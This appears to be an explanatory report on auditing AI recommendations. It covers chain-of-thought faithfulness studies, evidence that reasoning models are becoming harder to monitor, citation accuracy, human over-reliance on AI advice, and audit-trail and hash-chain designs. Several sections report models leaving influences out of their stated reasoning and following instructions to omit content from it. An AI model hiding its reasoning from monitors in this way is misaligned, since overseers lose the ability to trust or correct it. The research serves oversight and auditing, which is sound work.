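| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

This pattern suggests that stated reasons may be more useful for catching misconduct than for recording what drove a recommendation. The hint was acknowledged in the reasoning most often when using it looked like cheating, and least often when it was just an earlier answer. Most recommendations depend on similarly unremarkable things, such as what the shop ordered last time. Young also cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles that found a much wider gap, with harmful hints acknowledged 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less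 than 2 percent.

The percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applies three methods to the same 10,276 cases and gets three different rates. When the hint was a professor's opinion, a method that started with a keyword search found an acknowledgement in 97.3 percent of cases, while the judge found one in 53.9 percent. The keywords match any mention of the professor, whereas the judge assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

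A reader of a stored chain of thought faces the same problem. If the text mentions the professor's opinion and then argues for the same answer on other grounds, the reader can't tell whether the opinion or those grounds determined the answer. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 percent, nearly double Anthropic's. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

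The answer that a customer sees is a much poorer record than the model's reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint and searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words connected with that hint. The words appeared in both texts in 32.4 percent of cases, only in the reasoning in 55.4 percent, and in neither in 11.8 percent. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93 percent of the reasoning texts and in none of its 819 answers. These shares are rough, because a keyword search misses paraphrases and counts common words like "source" even when they have nothing to do with the hint. Still, a firm that keeps only the answers clearly loses much of the evidence.

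### Influences that arrive in a file

In these experiments, the hint came with the question. A firm's system is more likely to pick up influences by opening emails, customer profiles or browsing histories. Gema, Rajani and colleagues tested whether this difference matters (*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, 2026). They gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of the user's views.

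The evidence appeared, in the same wording, either in the user's message or in a tool's output, as if the model had opened a file. It was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. The team counted only cases where the model took no firm position without the evidence.

Mentioning the user's views wasn't enough. The reasoning had to state a decision to tailor the answer to them. If f is the share of answers that follow the user's views, and d is the share of those whose reasoning states the decision, then the share of all answers with an unrecorded influence is

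u = f · (1 − d)

For example, if half the answers follow the user's views and the reasoning states the decision to do so in 60 percent of those, the record omits this influence for 20 percent of all answers.

For all 15 models, d was lower when the evidence came through a tool, by 0.08 to 0.77. It was also lower for raw material than for summaries. An email that the shop's model opens by itself is raw material that comes through a tool, so its influence is the kind least likely to appear in the reasoning.

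Asking the models for better records didn't reliably help. An instruction to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between tool and message for seven models. For one of them, Qwen 3.5, the gap narrowed mostly because the model left more influences from the user's message unrecorded. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 0.07.

Gema and colleagues also had two other language models search the transcripts for tailored answers. For the newer model, seeing the reasoning made a detectable difference only when the evidence was in the user's message. An auditor reading the same transcripts may well have the same trouble.

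### Visible reasoning in late 2026

There is still a good case for keeping the reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. If the shop's log contains "the supplier wants a larger order, so I will round up", an investigator has a strong lead. The absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence that the email had no effect.

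Since then, visible reasoning has become less informative. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before release, defines *monitorability* in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that several of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on the same tests, that some are weakening faster than they anticipated.

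One of these properties is the need to write things down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the findings, reports that earlier models, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student up to about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40. The shop's order takes a person with a calculator about a minute, so a current model could easily arrive at 1,080 before writing any reasons. The steps it then prints could be correct without having helped produce the figure.

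Extra text can improve a model's accuracy even when the text contains no reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested models with such text, called filler tokens, which raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8 to 57.0 percent on one of two tasks. Some of the useful calculation therefore took place inside the network and did not appear in the visible text.

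Recent models are also better than earlier ones at following instructions about what to leave out of their reasoning, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use. Stored reasoning is therefore hard to interpret without the instructions the model received, and a firm should keep the two together.

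OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked for the causes of both changes. Models that predict text better after their initial training can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and some changes to a network's design have the same effect. Later training with rewards, or on text that other models wrote, can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

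Monitorability has already fallen in at least one model in use. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's own documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" compared with earlier models. A firm that found one model's stored reasoning useful therefore can't assume that the next model's will be as useful. It could plant hints in a few hundred of its past cases, measure how often the model's reasoning mentions them, and repeat the test whenever it changes models.

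### Citations as drivers

Cited documents seem more reliable than a model's stated reasoning because anyone can open them. Many systems now use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the best matches before it answers. In *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, Alu and Oluwadare outline such a system for doctors but haven't built it.

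In one design, curators store guidelines and studies with the author, date, version and a grade for the strength of the evidence. When a doctor asks about a patient, the software translates everyday terms into standard ones, such as "high blood pressure" into "hypertension", and retrieves relevant passages. The model then writes an answer that cites a numbered source for each point. A log records the question, the sources and the answer.

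The model generates these reference numbers as it generates any other text, so it can attach a real source to a claim that the source doesn't support. Software can easily check that a cited document was among those retrieved, but checking whether the document supports the claim requires comparing the two. Alu and Oluwadare list citation accuracy among the problems their design still has to solve.

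A firm should measure the error rate on its own documents, because small error rates compound. If each citation has a 95 percent chance of supporting its claim and a recommendation has ten independent citations, the chance that all ten support their claims is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent.

Suppose the shop's model writes that the promotion will add 20 percent to sales and cites last year's promotion report, which gives that figure. The citation is correct, but it doesn't show that the report was a driver of the recommended order. The model may have produced the order first and then found a document to match.

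Alu and Oluwadare criticise existing systems for attaching evidence after the model has finished reasoning, and want the model to reason only from verified sources. Instructing it to do so may help, but doesn't remove what it learned in training. The manager can test the citation by changing 20 percent to 10 percent in a copy of the report and running the model again. If the model multiplies the effects as she does, the order should fall from 1,080 to 965. If the order stays at 1,080, the report wasn't a driver.

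A correct citation also doesn't show what evidence was left out. Another report might describe a promotion that added only 5 percent, and the search might not have found it or the model might not have used it. The shop can tell later which happened only if it keeps the full list of retrieved passages, including those the model didn't cite. The citation also doesn't show that the source applies. If last year's promotion ran in December, some of its 20 percent increase may have come from people buying presents.

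### Calculations that ordinary software runs

A firm can avoid relying on a model's account of its own reasoning by having the model draft something that other software executes. Young describes an early version called Faithful CoT, in which a language model translates a question into a program, in a language such as Python, and a separate solver runs it. The program's steps are faithful because running them produces the answer. Young notes that this doesn't work for open-ended questions that nobody can translate into symbols.

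The shop's order is easy to translate. The model might draft this:

| Line | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Usual weekly sales | 1,000 | Sales records |
| Promotion effect | +20% | Last year's report |
| Price cut | 10% | Manager's plan |
| Elasticity | −1.5 | Assumption |
| Stock on hand | 300 | Stock count |
| Formula | Effects multiply, then subtract stock | Assumption |

A spreadsheet calculates 1,080 from these lines. The manager can check each value against its basis and change any line to see how much it affects the result. These checks apply to the order only if the shop orders the quantity the spreadsheet calculates. If it orders a number that the model printed beside the table, the table is just another explanation from the model.

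The language model could instead draft a set of rules, such as the decision table that determines which orders a person must check. Once the buyer has approved the table, the model takes no part in individual decisions. This could also reduce the work of writing rules by hand. Having the model draft a new calculation for every product each week saves less work, because someone has to review each draft.

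Many decisions involve evidence that doesn't reduce to arithmetic. The argument graphs that Moghaddam proposes are meant for these, with separate entries for claims, rules, evidence, assumptions, inferences and uncertainty. Besides requiring evidence or a labelled assumption for each claim, the checking program tests four things:

- The evidence comes from an approved type of source.
- The argument includes every step that the rules require, such as a mandatory eligibility check.
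- No two claims conflict unless the graph shows the conflict openly.
- Each part that the model wrote is linked to the model version, the prompt version, the retrieved documents and any human edits.

If a draft fails, the program lists the violations and starts repairs, which may involve new evidence, a new draft or a person's corrections. This makes missing steps easy to catch. But a model that redrafts until it passes will eventually produce a well-formed argument for many conclusions, including some bad ones, so someone still has to read the evidence.

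### Why the model chose that structure

The spreadsheet shows how 1,080 follows from the draft, but not why the model wrote that draft. Instead of multiplying the two effects, the model could have added them or used the economists' curve for elasticity, and a reviewer could accept any of the three formulas. If the supplier's email led the model to choose the curve, the shop would order 25 more units than with multiplication, and every line of the calculation would still be correct. An influence on the choice of −1.5 over −1.2 could go unnoticed in the same way.

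The model's written reasons for choosing a formula are weak evidence here too, so the shop needs to experiment. It could have the model draft the calculation 50 times with the email among the files and 50 times without it. If the orders are consistently higher with the email, the email affects the drafts, whether or not any of them mentions it. Such experiments only detect influences that somebody thinks to test.

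The shop can also limit the model's choices by having a person set the formula and log the reason for it. The model would then supply only the values and a source for each. The supplier's email could still affect the elasticity, but the manager would have one number to question instead of a whole calculation. She would lose some of the flexibility that makes language models attractive, because a fixed formula has no place for a street festival that the model noticed in her emails. However, she could let the model propose an extra line for the festival and decide herself whether to include it.

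## Do people decide better when they can see the drivers?

A calculation that the shop's manager can check protects her only if she reads it and notices any errors. In most experiments, people who see the drivers decide about as well as people who see only the recommendation, although the usual argument for showing drivers is that people will then reject bad recommendations and accept good ones. People do better when the drivers make an error quick to spot, but in some experiments they accept more bad advice than they would without seeing the drivers.

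*Over-reliance* is the share of wrong recommendations that a person accepts. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and ignore information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea of automation bias to aviation research and cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

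### What counts as a better decision

For yes-or-no decisions, the accuracy of a person who receives recommendations is

a·r + (1 − a)(1 − o)

Suppose 80 percent of an AI's recommendations are right, and a user accepts 90 percent of the right ones and 50 percent of the wrong ones (her over-reliance). She then decides correctly 82 percent of the time. If an explanation makes her 4 percentage points more likely to accept any recommendation, right or wrong, her accuracy rises to 84.4 percent, although she is no better at telling good advice from bad.

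*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations had raised people's accuracy in earlier studies, but the AI alone would have done better. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 percent of the time on their own and 74.6 percent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0 percent of the time.

Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89 percent of the time. Those who also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the answer were right 88 percent of the time, which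 was not significantly different.

The explanations tended to help when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and the logic questions but raised it by 5 percent on the book reviews. The team suggests that most people could spot the AI's mistakes about books themselves, and so learned to rely on it less.

### A readable formula for flat prices

Highlighted words are an after-the-fact explanation, so people might have had good reason to ignore them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by testing a model that people could inspect. In four experiments, 3,800 people in total estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a weighted sum. Some saw the formula and others saw only its output. The formula used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or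 eight, but both versions gave the same prediction for nearly every flat.

People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-input black box, even though following them more closely would have made them more accurate on ordinary flats.

The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced this flat $700,000 higher than a one-bathroom flat of the same size. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The result held in a second experiment with 750 people and prices closer to the American median. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout.

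### When checking is cheap

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance. The 731 participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

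The highlighted route made no detectable difference to over-reliance on small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance on the largest, a 50-by-50 grid. Following a coloured line through a maze that size takes much less effort than solving it alone. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information but were harder to check, and they were no better than the bare suggestion. In another version, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. Paying people 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct answer also reduced over-reliance.

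Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. A simple version of this trade-off is that checking is worthwhile when

p·q·L > c

where p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, q the chance that the check would reveal the error, L the loss it would prevent, and c the cost of checking.

Suppose one in ten of the shop's orders is wrong, each error costs €40, and the manager catches half of them by reading the table of drivers. Each check then saves €2 on average. If it takes her five minutes and her time costs €30 an hour, the check costs €2.50, and she would do better to accept the order without checking it. If the table highlights the untested elasticity and she needs only one minute, the check costs 50 cents and is worth making. But if only one order in 50 is wrong, the check saves 40 cents on average, which is less than even a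 one-minute check costs. A more accurate model can therefore make people less likely to catch the errors that remain.

The mazes were an unusually favourable test because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. A list of drivers for a loan refusal rarely shows one. For example, "two missed payments" may be exactly what the model used, but the loan officer can't tell from the list that one of them belongs to somebody else.

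An explanation may make people more confident without making errors easier to find. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations from a language model raised participants' confidence in its answers but did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of classification tasks. People who received AI advice with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people without any help, but only 0.09 better than people who received the advice alone. On the beer reviews, where scores had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, a gain of 0.09 would be less than half a percentage point. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, this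 gain was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

Reviews of medical studies are also mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* includes 13 studies of explanations, of which five found better performance, six found no effect and two found worse performance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports improvements in 23 of 34 studies, but it draws largely on before-and-after comparisons, in which the effect of the AI's advice can be mistaken for the effect of the explanation that came with it.

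Language models write much more fluent explanations than the older methods, but this hasn't changed the overall result. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict incomes or students' results with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Written explanations didn't significantly change accuracy. People followed the model more often when its explanations were in neutral language, and did so at least as much when its predictions were wrong as when they were right.

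*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations. According to *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), recommendations without reasons improved the evaluators' decisions compared with no AI. The same recommendations with written reasons did not, although evaluators followed them more often.

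The best result for explanations comes from radiology. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. One group worked without AI, and the others received GPT-4's output in one of three formats:

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses accepted |
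|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues argue that the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether to trust the diagnosis. The last column shows less over-reliance with the reasoning than with the list of five, which supports this, but about the same over-reliance with the bare diagnosis, which does not. Part of the gain may reflect better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The gain remained after a statistical adjustment for this. It disappeared when the team kept only the cases on which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, though that also removed cases where the advice mattered most. Each group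 had only 23 to 30 radiologists, so the result needs repeating.

Over-reliance may also be weaker in ordinary practice than in experiments. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a real-world trial, physicians who had a chatbot's help wrote notes almost indistinguishable from those of physicians without it. That is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show whether the physicians would have caught a bad suggestion.

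### Designs that make checking easier

**Asking for the user's own judgement first.** In the third flat-price experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned that a model would help them. Seeing the formula then no longer made them worse at correcting the strange flats. The team also measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

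If the shop's manager first guesses 900 units, sees the model's 1,080 and orders 990, the manager gives the model a weight of 90/180, or 0.5. People gave about the same weight to the two-input formula and the eight-input black box. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgements is more accurate than having the AI advise the person.

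The effect of when advice appears varies by setting. Kokje (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, compared advice shown during and after people's own judgement and found no single best design. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnosis in which early suggestions helped doctors and late ones barely did. In an experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe, making people wait or think before they saw an explanation reduced over-reliance, but they also accepted fewer correct predictions. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

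**Flagging unusual or missing inputs.** The fourth flat-price experiment, with 800 people, added a warning when a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People then corrected the model's price more, and those who saw the formula did about as well as those who didn't. The researchers already knew which flats were unusual, but a working system would have to detect them. A flag for missing inputs, such as "no price trial for this product", is easier to generate because software can detect an empty field. Such a flag should help in the same way, but the experiment didn't test one.

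A confidence figure takes less time to read than a list of drivers, and it worked as well in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), by Ruth Cohen and colleagues, compared four kinds of help. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that people corrected 37.5 percent of the AI's errors when they saw its estimated probability of being right, and 16.2 percent when they saw a fluent explanation. The differences among the four kinds of help were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055), and the revised paper concludes that no single kind works best for every task.

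**Letting the user edit assumptions.** If the manager can lower the assumed elasticity and see the order fall, she can test her doubt in seconds. This ought to make checking easier, but the evidence is indirect. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite research showing that people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could modify its predictions. Greater willingness to use an algorithm doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, and in their own experiments people's adjustments made the estimates for ordinary flats worse on average. An editable table also lets a manager change the elasticity until it produces the order she already wanted, so the system should log each edit and the reason for it.

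### Drivers that the user never reads

Auditors and courts can benefit from a record of the drivers even if the person who made the decision ignored it. In the flat-price study, for instance, the researchers read the model's formula to look for a weakness, saw that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and so designed the three-bathroom flat. Participants who could see the same formula while pricing the flat were less likely to correct the model's price than participants who couldn't.

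An auditor is in much the same position as the researchers because she can compare thousands of refusals. She may find that a lender counted other people's missed payments against its applicants, even if every loan officer accepted the model's recommendations without looking at the drivers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them. A lender can do that and still store the drivers and assumptions behind every decision.

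## What must an audit trail record, and how can it be trusted?

An audit trail should let an investigator reconstruct a recommendation without relying on anyone's memory. It should record the inputs as they were at the time, the exact model and settings, any prompt and retrieved documents, the rules, the output, what the reviewer saw and did, and who approved the system. Cryptographic hashing takes little computation and can show whether anyone later changed the record, provided that an outsider holds a copy of the latest hash, but it can't show whether the record was true or complete when it was made.

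### The record of one loan refusal

The lender with the black-box formula refused an applicant whose two missed payments and 40 percent use of her credit limit gave her a 12 percent risk of default. Suppose a language model also summarised her file for the loan officer. A full record of the refusal might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | No. 48213, 12 May 2026, 14:02, loan of €12,000 |
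| Inputs | 2 missed payments, 40% of limit used (copy of credit bureau file, fetched 14:01) |
| Scoring model | Version 3.2, file fingerprint 9c41… |
| Settings | Credit use rounded to the nearest tenth |
| Summary for the officer | Text of the summary, language model version, prompt version 6 |
| Documents given to the language model | Bureau file, lending policy version 12 |
| Rule | Refuse if risk is above 10% (lending policy version 12) |
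| Output | Risk 12%, recommendation to refuse |
| Drivers | Missed payments +6 points, credit use +4 points, against a borrower with none missed and 20% used |
| Assumption | Borrowers will behave as they did in 2022–2025 (assumptions log, entry 14) |
| What the officer saw | Risk, drivers and summary, but not the bureau file |
| What the officer did | Officer 117 accepted the refusal at 14:03 |
| Approval of the system | Head of credit risk, 3 March 2026, for loans up to €10,000 |
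| Where to challenge it | Credit review desk |

The lender has to copy the inputs because a link would show the bureau's current file. One of the two missed payments belonged to someone else. If the bureau has since deleted it, the link will show only one, and the model will appear to have miscalculated.

*AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (Alnasir, 2026) says a record should identify at least the model version, the inputs, the rule or threshold and the path the system took. That would be enough to check the arithmetic here, but it would not cover the officer's part in the decision. TechTarget points out that a person who makes the final decision may have seen only the summary or score that the software presented. This officer never saw the bureau file and had little chance of noticing the wrong payment. The record also shows that the applicant asked for more than the €10,000 limit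 in the model's approval.

### Events over the life of a system

The lender can only link a refusal to an approval if someone recorded the approval. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a log that covers the whole life of a system built on a language model:

| Stage | What the log should contain |
|---|---|
| Building the original model | Data sources and licences, training settings, decision to release |
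| Choosing a model | Version, supplier, permitted and excluded uses, responsible owner |
| Adapting and testing it | Data and prompt versions, test results and their scope, decision to deploy |
| Deployment | Live version and settings, which users have access, who can reverse a change |
| Operation | Usage, regular checks, complaints, incidents and fixes |

The log records human decisions as separate entries. An *approval* might allow a model to go live, and a *waiver* permits a departure from a standard control for a limited time or purpose. In an *attestation*, someone vouches for a statement, such as that the licences cover the training data. Each entry gives the person responsible, the reason, the systems it applies to, any limits and the supporting documents. In many firms this information is scattered across emails and tickets.

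Ojewale and colleagues divide the design into capture, store and use:

- **Capture.** Small programs attached to existing tools write an entry whenever, say, training ends or someone changes a setting. People enter approvals, waivers and attestations through a form.
- **Store.** The entries go into a log that accepts additions but reveals changes and deletions.
- **Use.** An investigator filters the entries by model or deployment, rebuilds the timeline and checks that nobody has altered it.

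All audit trail entries share a few core fields, including the time, the person or program responsible, the type of event and the model concerned. An industry could add its own rules, such as a ban on deploying a model without an approval that covers the deployment. A supplier that won't share its full log can publish a signed reference to an entry, along with a few non-secret fields, so that a lender can link to the entry.

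In one of the paper's examples, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. From the log, the bank could learn which model and prompt were live and who had approved them. It would still have to interview staff and examine the conversation to find out why the advice was wrong, because a log shows the order of events but not their causes. Ojewale and colleagues built a small working version and describe the extra work for developers as modest, but the paper doesn't report a trial in a firm.

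### Two formats for a single decision

Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, proposes a format for individual decisions. It has six parts:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Context | Inputs, their sources and versions |
| Logic | Rules or model used, output |
| Boundary | Other systems involved and what happens if one fails |
| Quality | Confidence, missing or outdated data |
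| Human override | Who changed the output, from what to what, and why |
| Time | Time, sequence number, fingerprints, how long to keep the record |

Solozobov compared the format with more than 25 existing ones and found none that covered models, rules, links between systems and human oversight together. A minimal record takes about 200 to 500 bytes, and a full one about 5 to 20 kilobytes. A lender with a million applications a year would therefore need at most about 20 gigabytes a year for full records, which an ordinary laptop can hold. Speed is a bigger problem than storage for firms that screen thousands of payments a second. They could keep minimal records for routine cases and full ones for risky cases.

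Much of this information has to come from extra logging. A later paper, *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026), estimates how many of the six parts each type of system produces by itself. Systems of hand-written rules produce five, systems that combine rules with a learned model produce three, and learned models with human review produce one. Teams of language-model agents, which divide a task among themselves, produce none. Extra logging could partly fill two of the parts for such teams, but Solozobov considers the other four unattainable. The ratings are one researcher's judgement of typical designs, so a particular system may do better or worse.

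Brandes, who wants a single record made at the time of the decision, starts from what its readers need to do. They should be able to explain the decision, know what they may rely on it for, work it out again and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these uses:

- What did someone claim, and who claimed it?
- Why was the matter not already settled?
- What material did the decider consider?
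- Who or what decided?
- Which rule applied, and how?
- What was the result, and where and for how long does it hold?
- What does the result not establish?
- What must stay true for it to hold?
- Can someone repeat the decision, and which parts can't they repeat?
- On what grounds can someone challenge it, and where?

Solozobov's format has no dedicated field for what a decision doesn't establish or where to challenge it, and both would be useful here. The refusal doesn't establish that the applicant is too risky for a €5,000 loan, but another lender that sees only "refused" might assume so. Brandes's questions don't cover details such as what happens when a connected system fails. Neither format has a place for what the officer saw or who approved the model, so the lender would have to add what the officer saw and link to a log like that of Ojewale and colleagues for the approval.

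In both formats, the record should be made at or soon after the time of the decision. Brandes's format flags any record made more than 24 hours later, because a reader can't tell whether a later account is a rationalisation. Solozobov's format seals the record when the decision is made and stores later information, such as whether the borrower defaulted, in a separate linked record.

No format can force people to fill it in properly. Brandes emptied three records as far as the format allowed, and they still passed the format check with all 19 answer fields blank. Brandes also examined 25 real statements from a European Union database in which online platforms explain restrictions on content and accounts. In 18, no free-text field explained why the item broke the rule. One contained only the word "VIDE", French for "empty", in a required field. The sample is small, and a language model coded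 the statements before Brandes checked the coding.

### Provenance graphs

A decision that passes through several systems is easier to trace as a graph. PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), uses three kinds of nodes. *Entities* are data and documents, *activities* are processes, and *agents* are the people, organisations or programs responsible. Named relations link them. Part of the graph for the loan refusal would be:

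- The scoring run *used* the bureau file and model 3.2.
- The 12 percent risk *was generated by* the scoring run.
- The scoring run *was associated with* the lender.
- The refusal *was derived from* the 12 percent risk.
- The refusal *was attributed to* officer 117.

An investigator can follow these links back from the refusal to the bureau file. Someone who learns that the file is wrong can also follow them forward to find every other decision that used it.

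*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the PROV standard to AI agents, which are programs that use a model to plan and carry out tasks. An AI agent becomes a type of PROV agent, each tool use or model call is an activity, and prompts and responses are entities. The graph also records the model's name, its provider and settings such as *temperature*, which controls how random the model's output is.

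They applied it to a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Sensors measure each layer, a simulation predicts the effect of different settings, and a language model chooses the settings for the next layer. A print may have thousands of layers, and one bad choice can affect those that follow. The graph lets an engineer trace a faulty layer back to the model's response, the prompt and the sensor data. The evaluation was preliminary because the live link between the sensors and the simulation was still under development.

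This kind of graph would give Solozobov's teams of agents a much better record of who passed what to whom, but it wouldn't show why an agent chose one option over another. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) adds that PROV can't directly express that one statement supports or contradicts another, so the lender's graph couldn't show whether the lending policy supports the language model's summary.

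### How a hash chain reveals changes

A *hash function* turns any file into a short code called its *hash* or fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, always gives the same code for the same file. Changing a single comma gives an unrelated code, and nobody knows a practical way to create a different file with the same code.

In a *hash chain*, each fingerprint depends on the current entry and the previous fingerprint:

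h(i) = H( h(i−1), entry i )

Here H is the hash function and h(i) is the fingerprint stored with entry i. For example, a toy hash function could add the number in the entry to the previous fingerprint, multiply the sum by 37 and keep the last three digits. The chain starts from 100. After a complaint, a manager changes the first entry from €10,000 to €15,000 so that the approval appears to cover the applicant's loan.

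| Entry | Number | Stored fingerprint | Recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model approved for loans up to €10,000 | 10, changed to 15 | 070 | 255 |
| Model refuses a €12,000 loan | 12 | 034 | 879 |
| Applicant complains after 31 days | 31 | 405 | 670 |

A checker who recalculates the first fingerprint gets 255, but the log contains 070. If the manager replaces 070 with 255, the second fingerprint no longer fits, because it should now be 879. Replacing the second breaks the third, so the manager has to rewrite every later fingerprint to hide the change.

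Someone with full control of the log can do that in seconds, and the new chain will be consistent. Deleting the newest entries also leaves a consistent chain. The lender therefore needs to give the latest fingerprint to someone it doesn't control, such as an auditor or a timestamping service. If an auditor holds the fingerprint 405, the manager can't pass off a chain that ends in 670 or one from which the complaint has been deleted. Entries made since the last fingerprint was sent can still be changed, so a lender that sends one once a day could rewrite up to a day of its log.

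*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) reports that recording an entry in a hash chain took about 22 microseconds, so a million entries would take about 22 seconds. Checking a chain of 100,000 entries took 1.21 seconds. In 2,000 trials, the program detected every entry that Nakrani had edited, moved, deleted or inserted. The mathematics guarantees this result, so the trials mainly confirm that the code works. The program doesn't yet send fingerprints to an outsider.

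A *Merkle tree* makes it easier to check a single entry. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes pairs of the results, and repeats this until one hash remains. The lender can prove that an entry belongs to a log of about a million by showing only 20 other hashes, so a court can check the applicant's record without seeing anyone else's. Solozobov cites a medical logging system that combined a Merkle tree with a hash chain and handled bursts of 12,000 entries a second. He estimates a rate of 300 to 1,000 a second for full decision records but hasn't measured it, and even 300 is far more than a lender needs.

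### Proving which model produced an output

A fingerprint can also serve as a *commitment*, which ties the lender to a particular model without revealing it. When the head of credit risk approves model 3.2, the lender gives its fingerprint to the supervisor. Two years later, the supervisor can ask for the model file, check that the fingerprint matches and rerun the model on the refused application. If the result is 12 percent, the record is probably right, although another model could have given the same figure. Matching results across thousands of past decisions would be much stronger evidence.

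A lender that wants to keep the model's weights secret even from the checker could use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the committed model produces the 12 percent figure from the applicant's inputs. The lender's software writes the calculation as a list of additions and multiplications and commits to every intermediate result. The software must then pass random checks that a false calculation would almost certainly fail.

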